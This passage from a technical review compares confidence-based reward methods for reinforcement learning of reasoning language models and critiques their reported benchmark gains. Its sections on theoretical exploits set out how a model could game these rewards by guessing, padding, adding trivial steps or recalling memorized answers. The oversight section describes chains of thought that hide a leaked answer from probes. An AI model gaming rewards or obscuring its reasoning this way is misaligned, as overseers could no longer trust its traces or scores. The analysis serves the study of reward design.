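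Zhang and colleagues' safeguard sets a floor of 0.8 on confidence. The hesitant response then gets a reward of −0.8 and an advantage of −0.14, so the update makes it less likely. In a group with no correct response, the least confident one can still get a positive advantage. This incentive to lower confidence disappears only once all eight confidences are below 0.8, which makes the rewards equal.

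### Theoretical exploit: guessing the answer

A trace can raise the gold answer's probability just by stating that answer. Suppose a model gives the gold answer, 540, a probability of 0.05, then writes "The answer is probably 540" without deriving it. If the probability rises to 0.60, PACR's gain is ln 12 = 2.48, which is larger than the gain from any step in the five-step trace.

The model doesn't see the gold answer, so it gains from guessing only when it happens to guess right. If 95% of its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess lowers the gold answer's probability to 0.01, guessing changes the log-probability by about −1.4 on average. Counting falls as well as rises is therefore a strong defence against guessing. A reward that ignored the falls would give an average of +0.12 per guess.

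Training still reinforces the traces that happened to guess correctly. If the trainer uses the same question again, the model will be more likely to state 540 immediately, so lucky guessing can turn into memorization. The outcome reward doesn't prevent this, because it also gives full credit for a lucky final answer. It only guards against traces that guess correctly but end with a wrong answer, which can earn at most 0.1 under Sparse-PACR, for example.

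Progressive confidence shaping rewards some guesses that the model later abandons. A failed trace with readings of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 gets a bonus of 0.4η, whether the model derived the right answer or guessed it. Gai and colleagues tried applying the shaping only to correct traces, which prevents this. With that change, the improvement over GRPO on the hard version of the Countdown arithmetic puzzle fell from 42 percentage points to 24. They ran this test to isolate the penalty for early confidence, but it also suggests that partial credit for failed traces is useful.

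### Theoretical exploit: many tiny steps

Sparse-PACR rewards the share of steps that raise the gold answer's probability, however small the rise. The five-step trace has four such steps and scores 0.8. If the model then adds 20 sentences that restate its answer, and each raises the probability very slightly, 24 of the 25 steps have positive gains. The score rises to 0.96 without any further reasoning. *ScalePRM* documented a similar problem, needless sub-steps, with a different reward.

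PACR's five-token minimum for a step doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary short sentence is long enough to count. The outcome reward is a better defence, because the confidence score has a weight of only 0.1, so the 20 extra sentences raise the total reward only from 0.980 to 0.996. The extra sentences matter most when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, since the confidence score then provides the only signal. Requiring a minimum gain would also help, but Yoon and colleagues count every gain above zero.

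Dense-PACR uses the size of each gain, so splitting a step doesn't increase the total. If the model's confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.14 and then to 0.40, the two gains are 1.03 and 1.05, which add up to the original 2.08. But Dense-PACR's scaling could encourage extra steps, because a trace with more steps than the others in its group gets the maximum value of 1 whenever its sum is positive.

Length penalties discourage the model from restating an answer it already has. In SHAPE, a full-length segment that starts and ends with a potential of 1 gets a shaping term of 0.3 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.03. SPAE roughly halves the outcome credit for steps after the solution.

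### Theoretical exploit: falling and recovering

A reward that counts rises but ignores falls can credit the same progress repeatedly. If the gold answer's probability goes from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.2 and up to 0.8 again, the net gain in log-probability is ln 4 = 1.39, but the two rises add up to 2.77. Dense-PACR also counts falls, so without discounting its rewards sum to 1.39 over the whole trace.

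SPAE is more vulnerable to gaming because its exponential gives a rise in potential more weight than an equal fall. With the batch assumed earlier, a fall from 1 to 0 gets −0.18 and the recovery gets +0.23, so each fall and recovery adds 0.05 to the trace's total. However, SPAE applies the −0.18 to the step that caused the fall, which discourages that step.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed a reward specifically to prevent repeated payments. (The first version, from February 2026, has the title *Discovering Process-Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning*.) Their Marginal Information Gain (MIG) measures the average log-probability of the gold answer's tokens after each step. It keeps a record of the highest reading so far, called a watermark, and pays only for the amount by which a new reading exceeds it:

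gₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier reading)

Here ℓₖ is the reading after step k. The payments add up to the highest reading minus the first one. For a single-token answer, the possible rewards compare as follows:

| Probability of the gold answer | Net gain | Sum of rises | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

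MIG prevents a model from collecting extra reward by repeatedly losing and regaining confidence. Wang and colleagues also prove that adding a detour doesn't change the reward if no reading in the detour exceeds the watermark and the later readings stay the same. They say that raw differences can reward a fall followed by a recovery. This is true of the recovery step alone, or of a reward that ignores falls, but when all the changes are summed, the fall offsets the recovery.

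In the third trace, the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, yet because of the watermark, MIG gives it as much reward as a trace that keeps the answer. A model could therefore list plausible answers one after another. Wrong answers wouldn't reduce its reward, which would peak when it listed the right one. Under the net gain, abandoning the right answer would cancel the reward.

Longer traces also have more chances to reach a new high by chance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the readings only fluctuate at random around a constant level, the highest of five will average 1.16 standard deviations above that level, and the highest of 20 will average 1.87. The model could earn this increase by adding steps that make no progress. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a mathematically invalid step can earn credit if it makes the gold answer more probable.

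MIG distinguishes between individual steps less than its formula suggests. The trainer adds up the step rewards and applies the resulting advantage equally to all the reasoning tokens in the trace. The total depends only on the first and highest confidence readings, and the first is the same for every trace of a question, so in practice MIG ranks traces only by their highest reading.

Wang and colleagues compared MIG with a reward based on the confidence reading at the end of the trace. On four text benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 63.0% with MIG and 60.5% with the final reading. They attribute the difference to locating progress within the trace. But by their formulas, both rewards give every step in a trace the same credit, so the experiment compares using the highest reading with using the last one.

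The outcome reward limits these exploits. The full method weights MIG at 0.01 and the outcome at 1. After scaling within a group of eight answers, MIG can add at most 0.026 to an answer's advantage. If only one answer is right, the outcome reward adds about 2.65 to that answer's advantage. When every answer fails, however, MIG may again be the only signal.

Removing the outcome reward didn't cause the kind of collapse found in *No Free Lunch*. MIG reached 63.0% without it, above the untrained model's 60.1% and slightly below the 63.9% from outcome-based training. These are single runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the results fit the view that a signal anchored to the gold answer is safer than certainty alone.

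### Theoretical exploit: padding the start

Progressive confidence shaping can reward a model for delaying its answer with padding. Suppose a trace has 5,000 tokens and reaches the right answer after 1,000, at the 20% checkpoint. If its confidence jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, its bonus is 0.5η. Now suppose the model writes 1,700 tokens of padding before it starts reasoning. It then reaches the answer after 2,700 of 6,700 tokens, just past the 40% checkpoint, so the jump is first measured at the 60% checkpoint and the bonus rises to 0.9η.

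With η at 0.5, as in the science experiments, the padding raises every token's advantage by 0.2. The outcome reward doesn't prevent this because the padded trace is still correct.

SHAPE's length tax wouldn't prevent it either, because it is close to zero until the model finds the answer. A fixed penalty per token would work, and about 0.00012 per token would cancel the increase in this example. But it would also discourage long reasoning on hard problems, where the extra tokens may be necessary.

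### Theoretical exploit: memorized answers

A model may have seen a training question and its answer before. If it already gives the answer when the trainer probes it at the start, rewards based on the size of the gain will be small. From a starting probability of 0.90, for example, the total log gain can't exceed ln(1/0.90) ≈ 0.11. Progressive confidence shaping gives no bonus when the model is certain throughout a trace. Sparse-PACR is more vulnerable, because a slow rise from 0.90 to 0.99 can still get the maximum score if every step raises the probability slightly.

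A model may also recall a memorized answer only after it starts writing. It might initially give the correct answer a probability of 0.02, then write the name and year of the competition, which triggers recall and raises the probability to 0.95. PACR's total gain is 3.86, the same as for the five-step derivation, and the model also receives the full outcome reward. Neither reward distinguishes recall from reasoning, so a trainer would have to exclude familiar questions or change the numbers in them.

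For questions about images, a trainer can test whether the model's answer depends on the image. Wang and colleagues replace the image with a blank one while keeping the question and the written reasoning. They multiply the MIG and outcome rewards by 0.38 if the gold answer's average log-probability is the same with either image, and by 0.99 if it is higher by 1 with the real image. With this visual gate, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0% on four visual benchmarks, compared with 56.1% without it.

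However, the gate can't reduce the training signal for a question that the model has memorized so well that every trace ignores the image. MIG rescales the rewards within each group after applying the gate. If all eight traces are equally predictable without the image, the gate multiplies their rewards by the same number, and the rescaling cancels this out. The gate can still favour a trace that depends on the image over one in the same group that doesn't.

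### What happens to human oversight?

A person supervising a model can read its chain of thought for mistakes or signs of misconduct. This works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. An outcome-only reward can distort the text indirectly, as when the Countdown models stopped writing out their reasoning. But this reward depends only on the final answer, so the wording of the chain of thought affects the score only if it changes that answer.

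Hiding the chain of thought from the grader is one way to limit training pressure on it. This doesn't work for a confidence reward, because the trainer has to feed the chain of thought to the model to measure its confidence. Any wording that changes the measured confidence can change the reward. Training then favours text that helps the model produce the gold answer, whether or not it helps a person follow the reasoning.

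The visual gate may favor reasoning traces that give a human reader less to check. The gate removes the image but leaves the written reasoning in place. If the trace describes everything relevant in the picture, the model may not need the image to predict the answer, so the gate reduces the reward. A trace that leaves out those details may keep more of its reward. This incentive follows from the formula, but finding out whether trained models learn to leave out details would require examining their traces.

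Training on confidence can also make forced early answers less useful to overseers as a test for premature confidence. On hard Countdown problems, the premature confidence score was −0.298 after progressive confidence shaping and −0.018 after GRPO. Gai and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign of more genuine reasoning. But the score is no longer independent evidence of that, because training directly rewarded lowering it and because it also falls when more traces end in the right answer.

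Measures outside the reward are more informative. Among traces that reached correct answers, OpenAI's o3-mini found flaws in 9.2% of those from the model trained with progressive confidence shaping and 23.5% of those from the model trained with GRPO. The shaped model solved far more problems, so the two sets of traces cover different problems, but the result suggests that shaping improved the reasoning in this case. In a separate test, the shaped models also acknowledged misleading hints more often.

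The danger is greater when a model has an incentive to hide how it got its answer. Gai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that exploited flaws in their rewards didn't mention this in their chains of thought. An early probe can expose a leaked answer in the prompt, because the model can answer correctly before it has done any reasoning. But a reward for low early confidence would also reinforce any wording that hid the leaked answer from the probe. Measured confidence would then rise gradually, as it does in a genuine derivation.

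## Do these rewards beat outcome-only training?

In their own papers, PACR, SHAPE, SPAE and progressive confidence shaping all beat an outcome-only baseline on average accuracy for every model tested. Most of the gains are below four percentage points. How far to trust gains of that size depends on how many problems the tests contain, how many times the researchers repeated the training, and how good the baseline was.

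### The results side by side

The scores for PACR, SHAPE and SPAE are averages over five or six benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics. Each score for progressive confidence shaping comes from one test. All these scores measure how often a single answer is right.

| Reward | Baseline | Training data | Starting model | Baseline accuracy | With the reward | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
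| Dense-PACR | Dr. GRPO | MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.7% | 44.2% | – |
| Dense-PACR | Dr. GRPO | MATH, harder levels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 52.6% | – |
| Dense-PACR | Dr. GRPO | MATH, harder levels | Qwen3-4B | 54.6% | 57.6% | – |
| SHAPE | GRPO | rStar2-Agent | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | −32% |
| SHAPE | GRPO | rStar2-Agent | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.6% | 59.4% | −30% |
| SHAPE | GRPO | rStar2-Agent | Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | −23% |
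| SPAE | DAPO | DAPO-Math-17K | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.7% | 63.9% | −17% |
| SPAE | DAPO | DAPO-Math-17K | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.1% | 60.2% | −18% |
| SPAE | DAPO | DAPO-Math-17K | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0% | 70.8% | −6% |
| Progressive shaping | GRPO | Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% | – |
| Progressive shaping | GRPO | Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% | – |
| Progressive shaping | GRPO | Science questions | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% | – |
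| Progressive shaping | GRPO | Science questions | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% | – |
| Progressive shaping | GRPO | Science questions | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% | – |
| Progressive shaping | GRPO | Hard DAPO problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% | – |

Yoon and colleagues report averaging three training runs with different random seeds. The other results appear to come from one run of each version. Reinforcement learning involves chance at every step, so the same method can score differently when run again.

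### How much depends on a few competition problems?

PACR's average gains owe a lot to AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. Leaving it out gives a rather different picture:

| Gain over Dr. GRPO, in points | Dense, all five tests | Dense, without AIME | Sparse, all five tests | Sparse, without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
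| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +3.0 | +0.4 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.0 | +2.1 | +0.7 | +2.7 |

On AIME, Dense-PACR solved three, four and two more problems than the baseline. The claim that it consistently beats the sparse variant also depends on AIME, because the sparse variant scores higher on Qwen3-4B when AIME is excluded.

The AIME scores don't look like averages of three runs, either. Each model gave one answer to each of the 30 problems, always choosing its most probable next token, so a single run must score a multiple of 1/30, while an average of three runs could be any multiple of 1/90. All nine AIME scores for Dr. GRPO and the two PACR variants are multiples of 1/30. If they were three-run averages, this would happen by chance about once in 20,000 times. But at least one score in another column, 81.9% on the 500 problems of MATH500, can't come from a single run unless it is a misprint,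 so the table may mix single runs and averages.

On Qwen3-4B, almost all of the gain that remains when AIME is excluded comes from OlympiadBench, where the baseline scored 46.8%, Sparse-PACR 54.4% and Dense-PACR 55.0%. Both variants improved by about eight points, which is encouraging, but both are compared with the same baseline score, so a baseline score that was low by chance would produce the same pattern.

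Gai and colleagues have a similar problem with their smallest mathematics model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is right, rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2025 and from 10.0% to 16.7% on the February 2025 problems of another competition, HMMT. Both tests have 30 problems, so each gain amounts to two problems. They also used HMMT performance to choose which training checkpoint to evaluate, so the HMMT result isn't an independent test.

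Ai and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling more answers, about 1,000 per benchmark (32 for each AIME problem, for example). The difference between two five-benchmark averages then has a standard error of at most about 0.9 points from answer sampling. SHAPE's gains are 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1 points, and it beat GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Random variation in the sampled answers can't explain these results, but random variation between training runs could explain some of the gains, because the five comparisons for each model all depend on the same two runs.

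SPAE's accuracy gains are less certain. Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, so the difference between two six-benchmark averages has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points. SPAE's gains over DAPO are 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8 points, which makes the two methods hard to distinguish on accuracy alone.

### Which baseline should count?

The most prominent results for SPAE compare it with the model before reinforcement learning. In their introduction, Wu and colleagues report that SPAE improved R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 6.7 points on AIME 2024, 3.3 on AIME 2025 and 1.1 on GPQA. Compared with the same model trained with DAPO, which ignores intermediate confidence, the gains are 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4. DAPO alone therefore produced more than half of the improvement on each benchmark.

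Wu and colleagues also trained Reinforce++-Baseline, which, like SPAE, rescales advantages over the whole training batch. SPAE beats it by 1.5, 0.8 and 1.4 points on the three models. Reinforce++-Baseline is arguably the closer control for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the ablations use it as the reference, but DAPO scores higher on average for all three models.

Outcome-only training slightly lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score, from 70.3% to 70.0% with DAPO and to 69.4% with the other baseline, while SPAE raised it to 70.8%. The model had already been trained extensively, so it may have had little left to learn from 17,000 problems.

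SPAE's advantage over DAPO also depends on its settings. Wu and colleagues varied the strength of the difference shaping (ξ) and of the saturation penalty (α) on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Setting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SPAE with ξ = 0.5 and α = 0.5 | 63.86% |
| Weaker shaping, ξ = 0.1 | 62.40% |
| Stronger shaping, ξ = 1.0 | 62.94% |
| Weaker penalty, α = 0.1 | 63.27% |
| Stronger penalty, α = 1.0 | 62.68% |
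| DAPO | 62.73% |

Two of the four alternatives do slightly worse than DAPO. Wu and colleagues call the method robust, which is fair in that no setting collapses, but results vary between settings by more than the gain they are trying to demonstrate. They compared the settings on the same six benchmarks they use for the main results. If they also used this comparison to choose the settings, the main result somewhat overstates the gain.

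The new methods generally benefit from extra tuning. Yoon and colleagues considered five weights for the outcome and four for the confidence signal, up to 20 combinations, and don't say which problems they used to choose among them. Gai and colleagues varied the shaping strength by task. An outcome-only baseline has no equivalent coefficient, so it has fewer chances to score well by luck unless the researchers tune its other settings as thoroughly.

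### Are the shorter answers a clearer benefit?

The evidence for shorter answers is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy, at least for SHAPE and SPAE. SHAPE used 23% to 32% fewer tokens than GRPO on average, and its answers were shorter on every benchmark with every model. SPAE used 6% to 18% fewer tokens than DAPO. Neither method lowered average accuracy.

It is less clear that measuring confidence caused the reduction. Ai and colleagues also trained with MRT, the earlier method based on forced answers, which has no explicit penalty for length:

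| Starting model | MRT's accuracy against GRPO | MRT's tokens against GRPO | SHAPE's accuracy against MRT | SHAPE's tokens against MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.2 points | −24% | +2.8 points | −10% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +1.5 points | −22% | +2.2 points | −11% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | −14% | +3.3 points | −11% |

MRT shortened answers by more than half as much as SHAPE did, while leaving accuracy unchanged on two of the three models. It is not obvious why answers became a quarter shorter, because MRT's formula, as Ai and colleagues give it, pushes the model in the same average direction as the outcome reward alone. Perhaps the code differs from the formula, or GRPO's scaling of advantages makes answers longer. Length may also vary a lot from run to run, in which case SHAPE's reduction is uncertain too.

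A GRPO run with a plain penalty per token would have been a useful control. Ai and colleagues discuss S-GRPO, a method that penalizes length, but don't include it in their main comparison. Wu and colleagues come closer to this control by testing two efficiency methods on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which starts at 61.1% accuracy with 9,023 tokens per answer. LC-R1 cut this to 4,598 tokens, but accuracy fell to 57.6%. DAST, which adapts length to difficulty, didn't reduce the number of tokens and scored 60.3%. SPAE looks much better, at 63.9% with 6,825 tokens. However, Wu and colleagues downloaded LC-R1 and DAST models that other groups had trained, so the training data and other settings differ as well as the reward.

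A harsher version of SPAE removes all outcome credit once the potential passes 0.9. It averaged 6,535 tokens and 62.7% accuracy, which is roughly DAPO's accuracy with a fifth fewer tokens. So a crude rule for when to stop rewarding text gets most of the saving, though it still needs the probe to find that point.

When answers have a token limit, a reward that makes a model more concise can raise accuracy by helping it finish within the limit, even if its reasoning is no better. Yoon and colleagues allowed 3,000 tokens per answer in training, and Gai and colleagues allowed 2,048 in their mathematics runs, which is tight for competition problems. The original PACR results don't include answer lengths, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this effect. It is less of a concern in the SHAPE and SPAE tests, which both allowed 32,768 tokens.

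### Why is the gain on hard Countdown so large?

The biggest gain by far is on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. In the hard version, the model gets four numbers of up to 30 and a target of up to 100. Accuracy rose from 19.1% with GRPO to 61.1% with progressive confidence shaping. In the easy version, with numbers of up to 10 and targets of up to 50, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

When Gai and colleagues shaped the reward only for correct traces, 24.0 points of the gain remained, so they conclude that penalizing premature confidence produces substantial gains by itself.

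This is hard to accept because the signal is so small. On hard Countdown, the shaping coefficient is 0.01, so the largest possible bonus or penalty is 0.009. When a group of eight has both right and wrong answers, GRPO gives the right ones an advantage at least 2 higher than the wrong ones, so shaping changes a correct trace's advantage by a percent or two at most. Shaping provides the whole signal only when all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because GRPO's own advantages are then zero. The all-wrong groups could matter a lot for the full method, since most groups are probably all wrong early on. But the version that shapes only correct traces gives those groups no signal, and it still gained 24 points.

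More likely, the GRPO run got stuck. Its Pass@128 was only 24.0%, barely above its accuracy with a single answer, while the shaped model's was 81.2%. A model that gains so little from 127 more attempts is giving much the same answers every time. Gai and colleagues also found that outcome-only training on Countdown sometimes produces models that stop writing out their reasoning. If small differences early in training can determine whether a run gets stuck, a tiny change to the reward could change the result, and so could a different random seed.

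The baseline figures are inconsistent in a way that fits this explanation. GRPO scores 19.1% on hard Countdown in the main results but about 30% in the appendix. The audit of reasoning flaws implies a lower figure than either. It found flaws in 93.5% of all GRPO traces and in 23.5% of the correct ones. Since only 6.5% of all traces were free of flaws, and 76.5% of the correct ones were, at most 8.5% of the audited traces could have been correct.

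The shaping may still have an effect. Reliably keeping models from getting stuck would be more valuable than a few extra points on a benchmark. But one success against one failure can't establish that the shaping does this, and Countdown runs with a 3-billion-parameter model take little enough compute to repeat ten times.

### Do the models solve problems they couldn't solve before?

A method can raise accuracy by making a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, or by enabling it to solve new ones. Pass@K with a large K helps tell these apart, because a problem counts as solved if any of the K answers is right.

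The best evidence that shaping leads to new solutions comes from Gai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 500 held-out hard problems. Progressive confidence shaping raised single-answer accuracy by 2.9 points and Pass@512 from 59.1% to 61.3%, a gain of about 11 problems. With shaping, the model did about as well in 8 attempts as it did in 16 without it (45.2% and 44.9%). This is a better test than AIME or HMMT because it has many more problems, though it still seems to compare one run with shaping to one without.

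SPAE shows no consistent gain of this kind. Wu and colleagues report Pass@16 for each benchmark, which gives these averages:

| Starting model | Before training | DAPO | Reinforce++-Baseline | SPAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.7% | 84.1% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.7% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.9% | 84.1% | 84.9% | 84.5% |

SPAE is best on only one of the three models, and on Qwen3-4B-Thinking every form of training reduced Pass@16, the share of problems that the model could solve in 16 attempts. These results are roughly what one would expect from a method designed to stop models from checking a right answer too long and abandoning it. A model that makes this mistake in some attempts will usually keep the right answer in at least one of 16, so preventing the mistake raises ordinary accuracy much more than Pass@16.

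### Does the reasoning itself improve?

Gai and colleagues are the only one of the four groups to audit the reasoning of their trained models, using o3-mini to look for flaws. The share of traces with at least one flaw fell in every comparison:

| Test | All traces, GRPO | All traces, shaped | Correct traces, GRPO | Correct traces, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easy | 29.0% | 23.0% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
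| Countdown, hard | 93.5% | 45.5% | 23.5% | 9.2% |
| Science questions, 1.7B model | 71.0% | 59.0% | 58.3% | 43.4% |

Gai and colleagues emphasize the 48-point fall in flaw rate on hard Countdown, but this mostly repeats the accuracy result. Before o3-mini reads a Countdown trace, a program checks the final equation and flags the trace if the equation misses the target or uses the wrong numbers. Nearly every failed trace therefore counts as flawed, however good its reasoning, so a model that solves more puzzles automatically has a lower flaw rate.

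The rates for correct traces avoid this problem, but they come from small samples. The Countdown percentages are all consistent with samples of 200 traces, with every wrong answer counted as a flaw. On the hard version, that would mean flaws in 4 of 17 correct traces for GRPO and 11 of 120 for the shaped model, a difference that could be chance. The easy version best supports the claim that shaping improves reasoning, with flaws in 18 of 160 correct traces for GRPO and 5 of 159 for the shaped model. Because the two models solved almost the same number of puzzles, the shaped model's advantage can't come from a very different set of problems.

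The science result is in the same direction, with a fall of 15 points among correct traces. But o3-mini found a flaw in more than half of GRPO's correct answers, so it may have counted small omissions as flaws that a teacher would let pass.

Gai and colleagues also added a misleading hint to each mathematics question and used a pattern-matching program to detect whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the acknowledgement rate rose from 15.2% after GRPO to 22.2% after shaping on AIME problems, and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with larger numbers. They interpret the increases as a sign of more faithful reasoning.

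The shaping never directly rewarded acknowledging the hint, so this is a more independent test than the premature confidence score. But the acknowledgement rate doesn't show whether a model is open about the hint's influence, since a model that doesn't mention the hint may have ignored it, and one that does may still follow it. A test of faithfulness would need the acknowledgement rate among traces in which the hint changed the answer. The rates are also still low, with more than three quarters of the AIME traces and nine tenths of the GSM-Hard ones not acknowledging the hint.

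### What happens outside mathematics?

Apart from hard Countdown, progressive confidence shaping made its largest gains when models were trained on multiple-choice questions from several sciences. The 5.8-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter model needs some caution because its GRPO baseline may have been a poor run. That baseline scored 71.7%, below the 73.9% of the 4-billion-parameter model after GRPO, though a larger model from the same family would normally do better. The comparison isn't exact, since the smaller model started from a base version that had no instruction training. Gai and colleagues also compare their 1.7-billion-parameter model with one trained by a rival method called SELF, but SELF is a weak baseline here because it scored 62.1%, while ordinary GRPO scored 68.5%.

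SHAPE and SPAE trained only on mathematics, but their developers tested the models on other subjects to see if the training had narrowed them. Ai and colleagues used the 198 hardest science questions of GPQA and a set of competitive programming problems called LiveCodeBench:

| Starting model | GPQA, GRPO | GPQA, SHAPE | LiveCodeBench, GRPO | LiveCodeBench, SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.6% | 38.4% | 19.1% | 22.3% |
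| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 40.6% | 41.7% | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 56.7% |

All six scores rose. The GPQA gains correspond to only two to four questions, but the programming gains are about as large as those in mathematics, which is surprising because the training included no programming. SPAE's gains over DAPO on a larger version of GPQA were smaller, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9 points. These tests show no sign that confidence rewards in mathematics harm other abilities. They are weaker evidence of how well the rewards would work for training in those other subjects, where a short gold answer may not exist. Ai and colleagues mention code generation as a case where progress would be difficult to measure.

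### What do the probes cost?

All these methods add computation to every training step, so some of their advantage might disappear if the baseline used the same total computation. Yoon and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of training steps and conclude that PACR learns faster. But each PACR step also involves scoring the gold answer after every sentence or so. The baseline, Dr. GRPO, could take more steps with the same computation, so the plot overstates PACR's advantage.

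Ai and colleagues report that training with SHAPE takes 1.17 times as much computation with eight segments as with one. They say the computation grows linearly with the number of segments, so 16 segments, their setting for the 4-billion-parameter model, would take about 1.36 times as much as one. The one-segment version isn't quite the same as GRPO, so the overhead relative to outcome-only training may be a little higher. They argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because it is needed only once, while the shorter answers save computation every time someone uses the model. That seems right for a model in regular use.

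SPAE can even recover the cost during training. Wu and colleagues counted the tokens per response over 32 training steps with the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Tokens in the response | Tokens in the probes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 9,153 | 0 | 9,153 |
| Reinforce++-Baseline | 9,214 | 0 | 9,214 |
| SPAE | 8,296 | 449 | 8,745 |

The responses became short enough to offset the tokens used by the probes. The model also doesn't train on the probe tokens, so they take less compute than ordinary ones. A token count leaves out the work of setting up each probe, but Wu and colleagues also plot accuracy on AIME 2024 against hours of training. That plot is the fairest comparison of compute in the four papers, and SPAE is ahead of both baselines there too.

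Progressive confidence shaping can require much more computation, depending on how it measures confidence. On Countdown, it samples 480 forced answers per puzzle (ten at each of six points in eight traces). In the mathematics and science runs, it reads the gold answer's probability directly, which takes only 48 readings per question.

In the main comparisons, the baselines get the same number of training answers per question as the confidence rewards, even though the probes require extra computation. A simple way to match that computation would be to give GRPO more answers per question. Larger groups of answers speed up learning, so this could close part of a gap of two or three points.

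### Which of the methods works best?

The published scores can't answer this, because the papers' baselines differ from one another by far more than any method differs from its own baseline. Three of the papers train a version of Qwen3-4B with an outcome-only reward and test it on the same two benchmarks:

| Outcome-only training of Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | Minerva-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, in the PACR experiments | 40.0% | 33.8% |
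| GRPO, in the SHAPE experiments | 71.3% | 48.1% |
| DAPO, in the SPAE experiments | 71.0% | 61.5% |

The AIME score is low because Yoon and colleagues kept answers short and switched off the model's built-in reasoning mode, so that it would have to learn to reason during training. The 13-point difference on Minerva-Math between the SHAPE and SPAE experiments probably has more to do with marking. Both use the same rule-based checker, but Wu and colleagues pass any answer it rejects to a language model, which can accept it as equivalent to the gold answer. SHAPE's gain of 3.1 points and SPAE's of 0.8 on Qwen3-4B were therefore measured with different starting points, training data and marking.

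SHAPE and MRT are the only two confidence rewards here that have been compared directly, and SHAPE did better on average accuracy and length with all three models. SHAPE's developers ran the comparison themselves, and their version of MRT may differ from the original, so a replication by another group would be useful. Yoon and colleagues also report results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME, which gets step scores from a second network. It averaged 48.0%, compared with 52.6% for Dense-PACR. But they took the PRIME score from Liu and colleagues, and their own Dr. GRPO baseline, which uses no step rewards, beat the PRIME model by 1.6 points.
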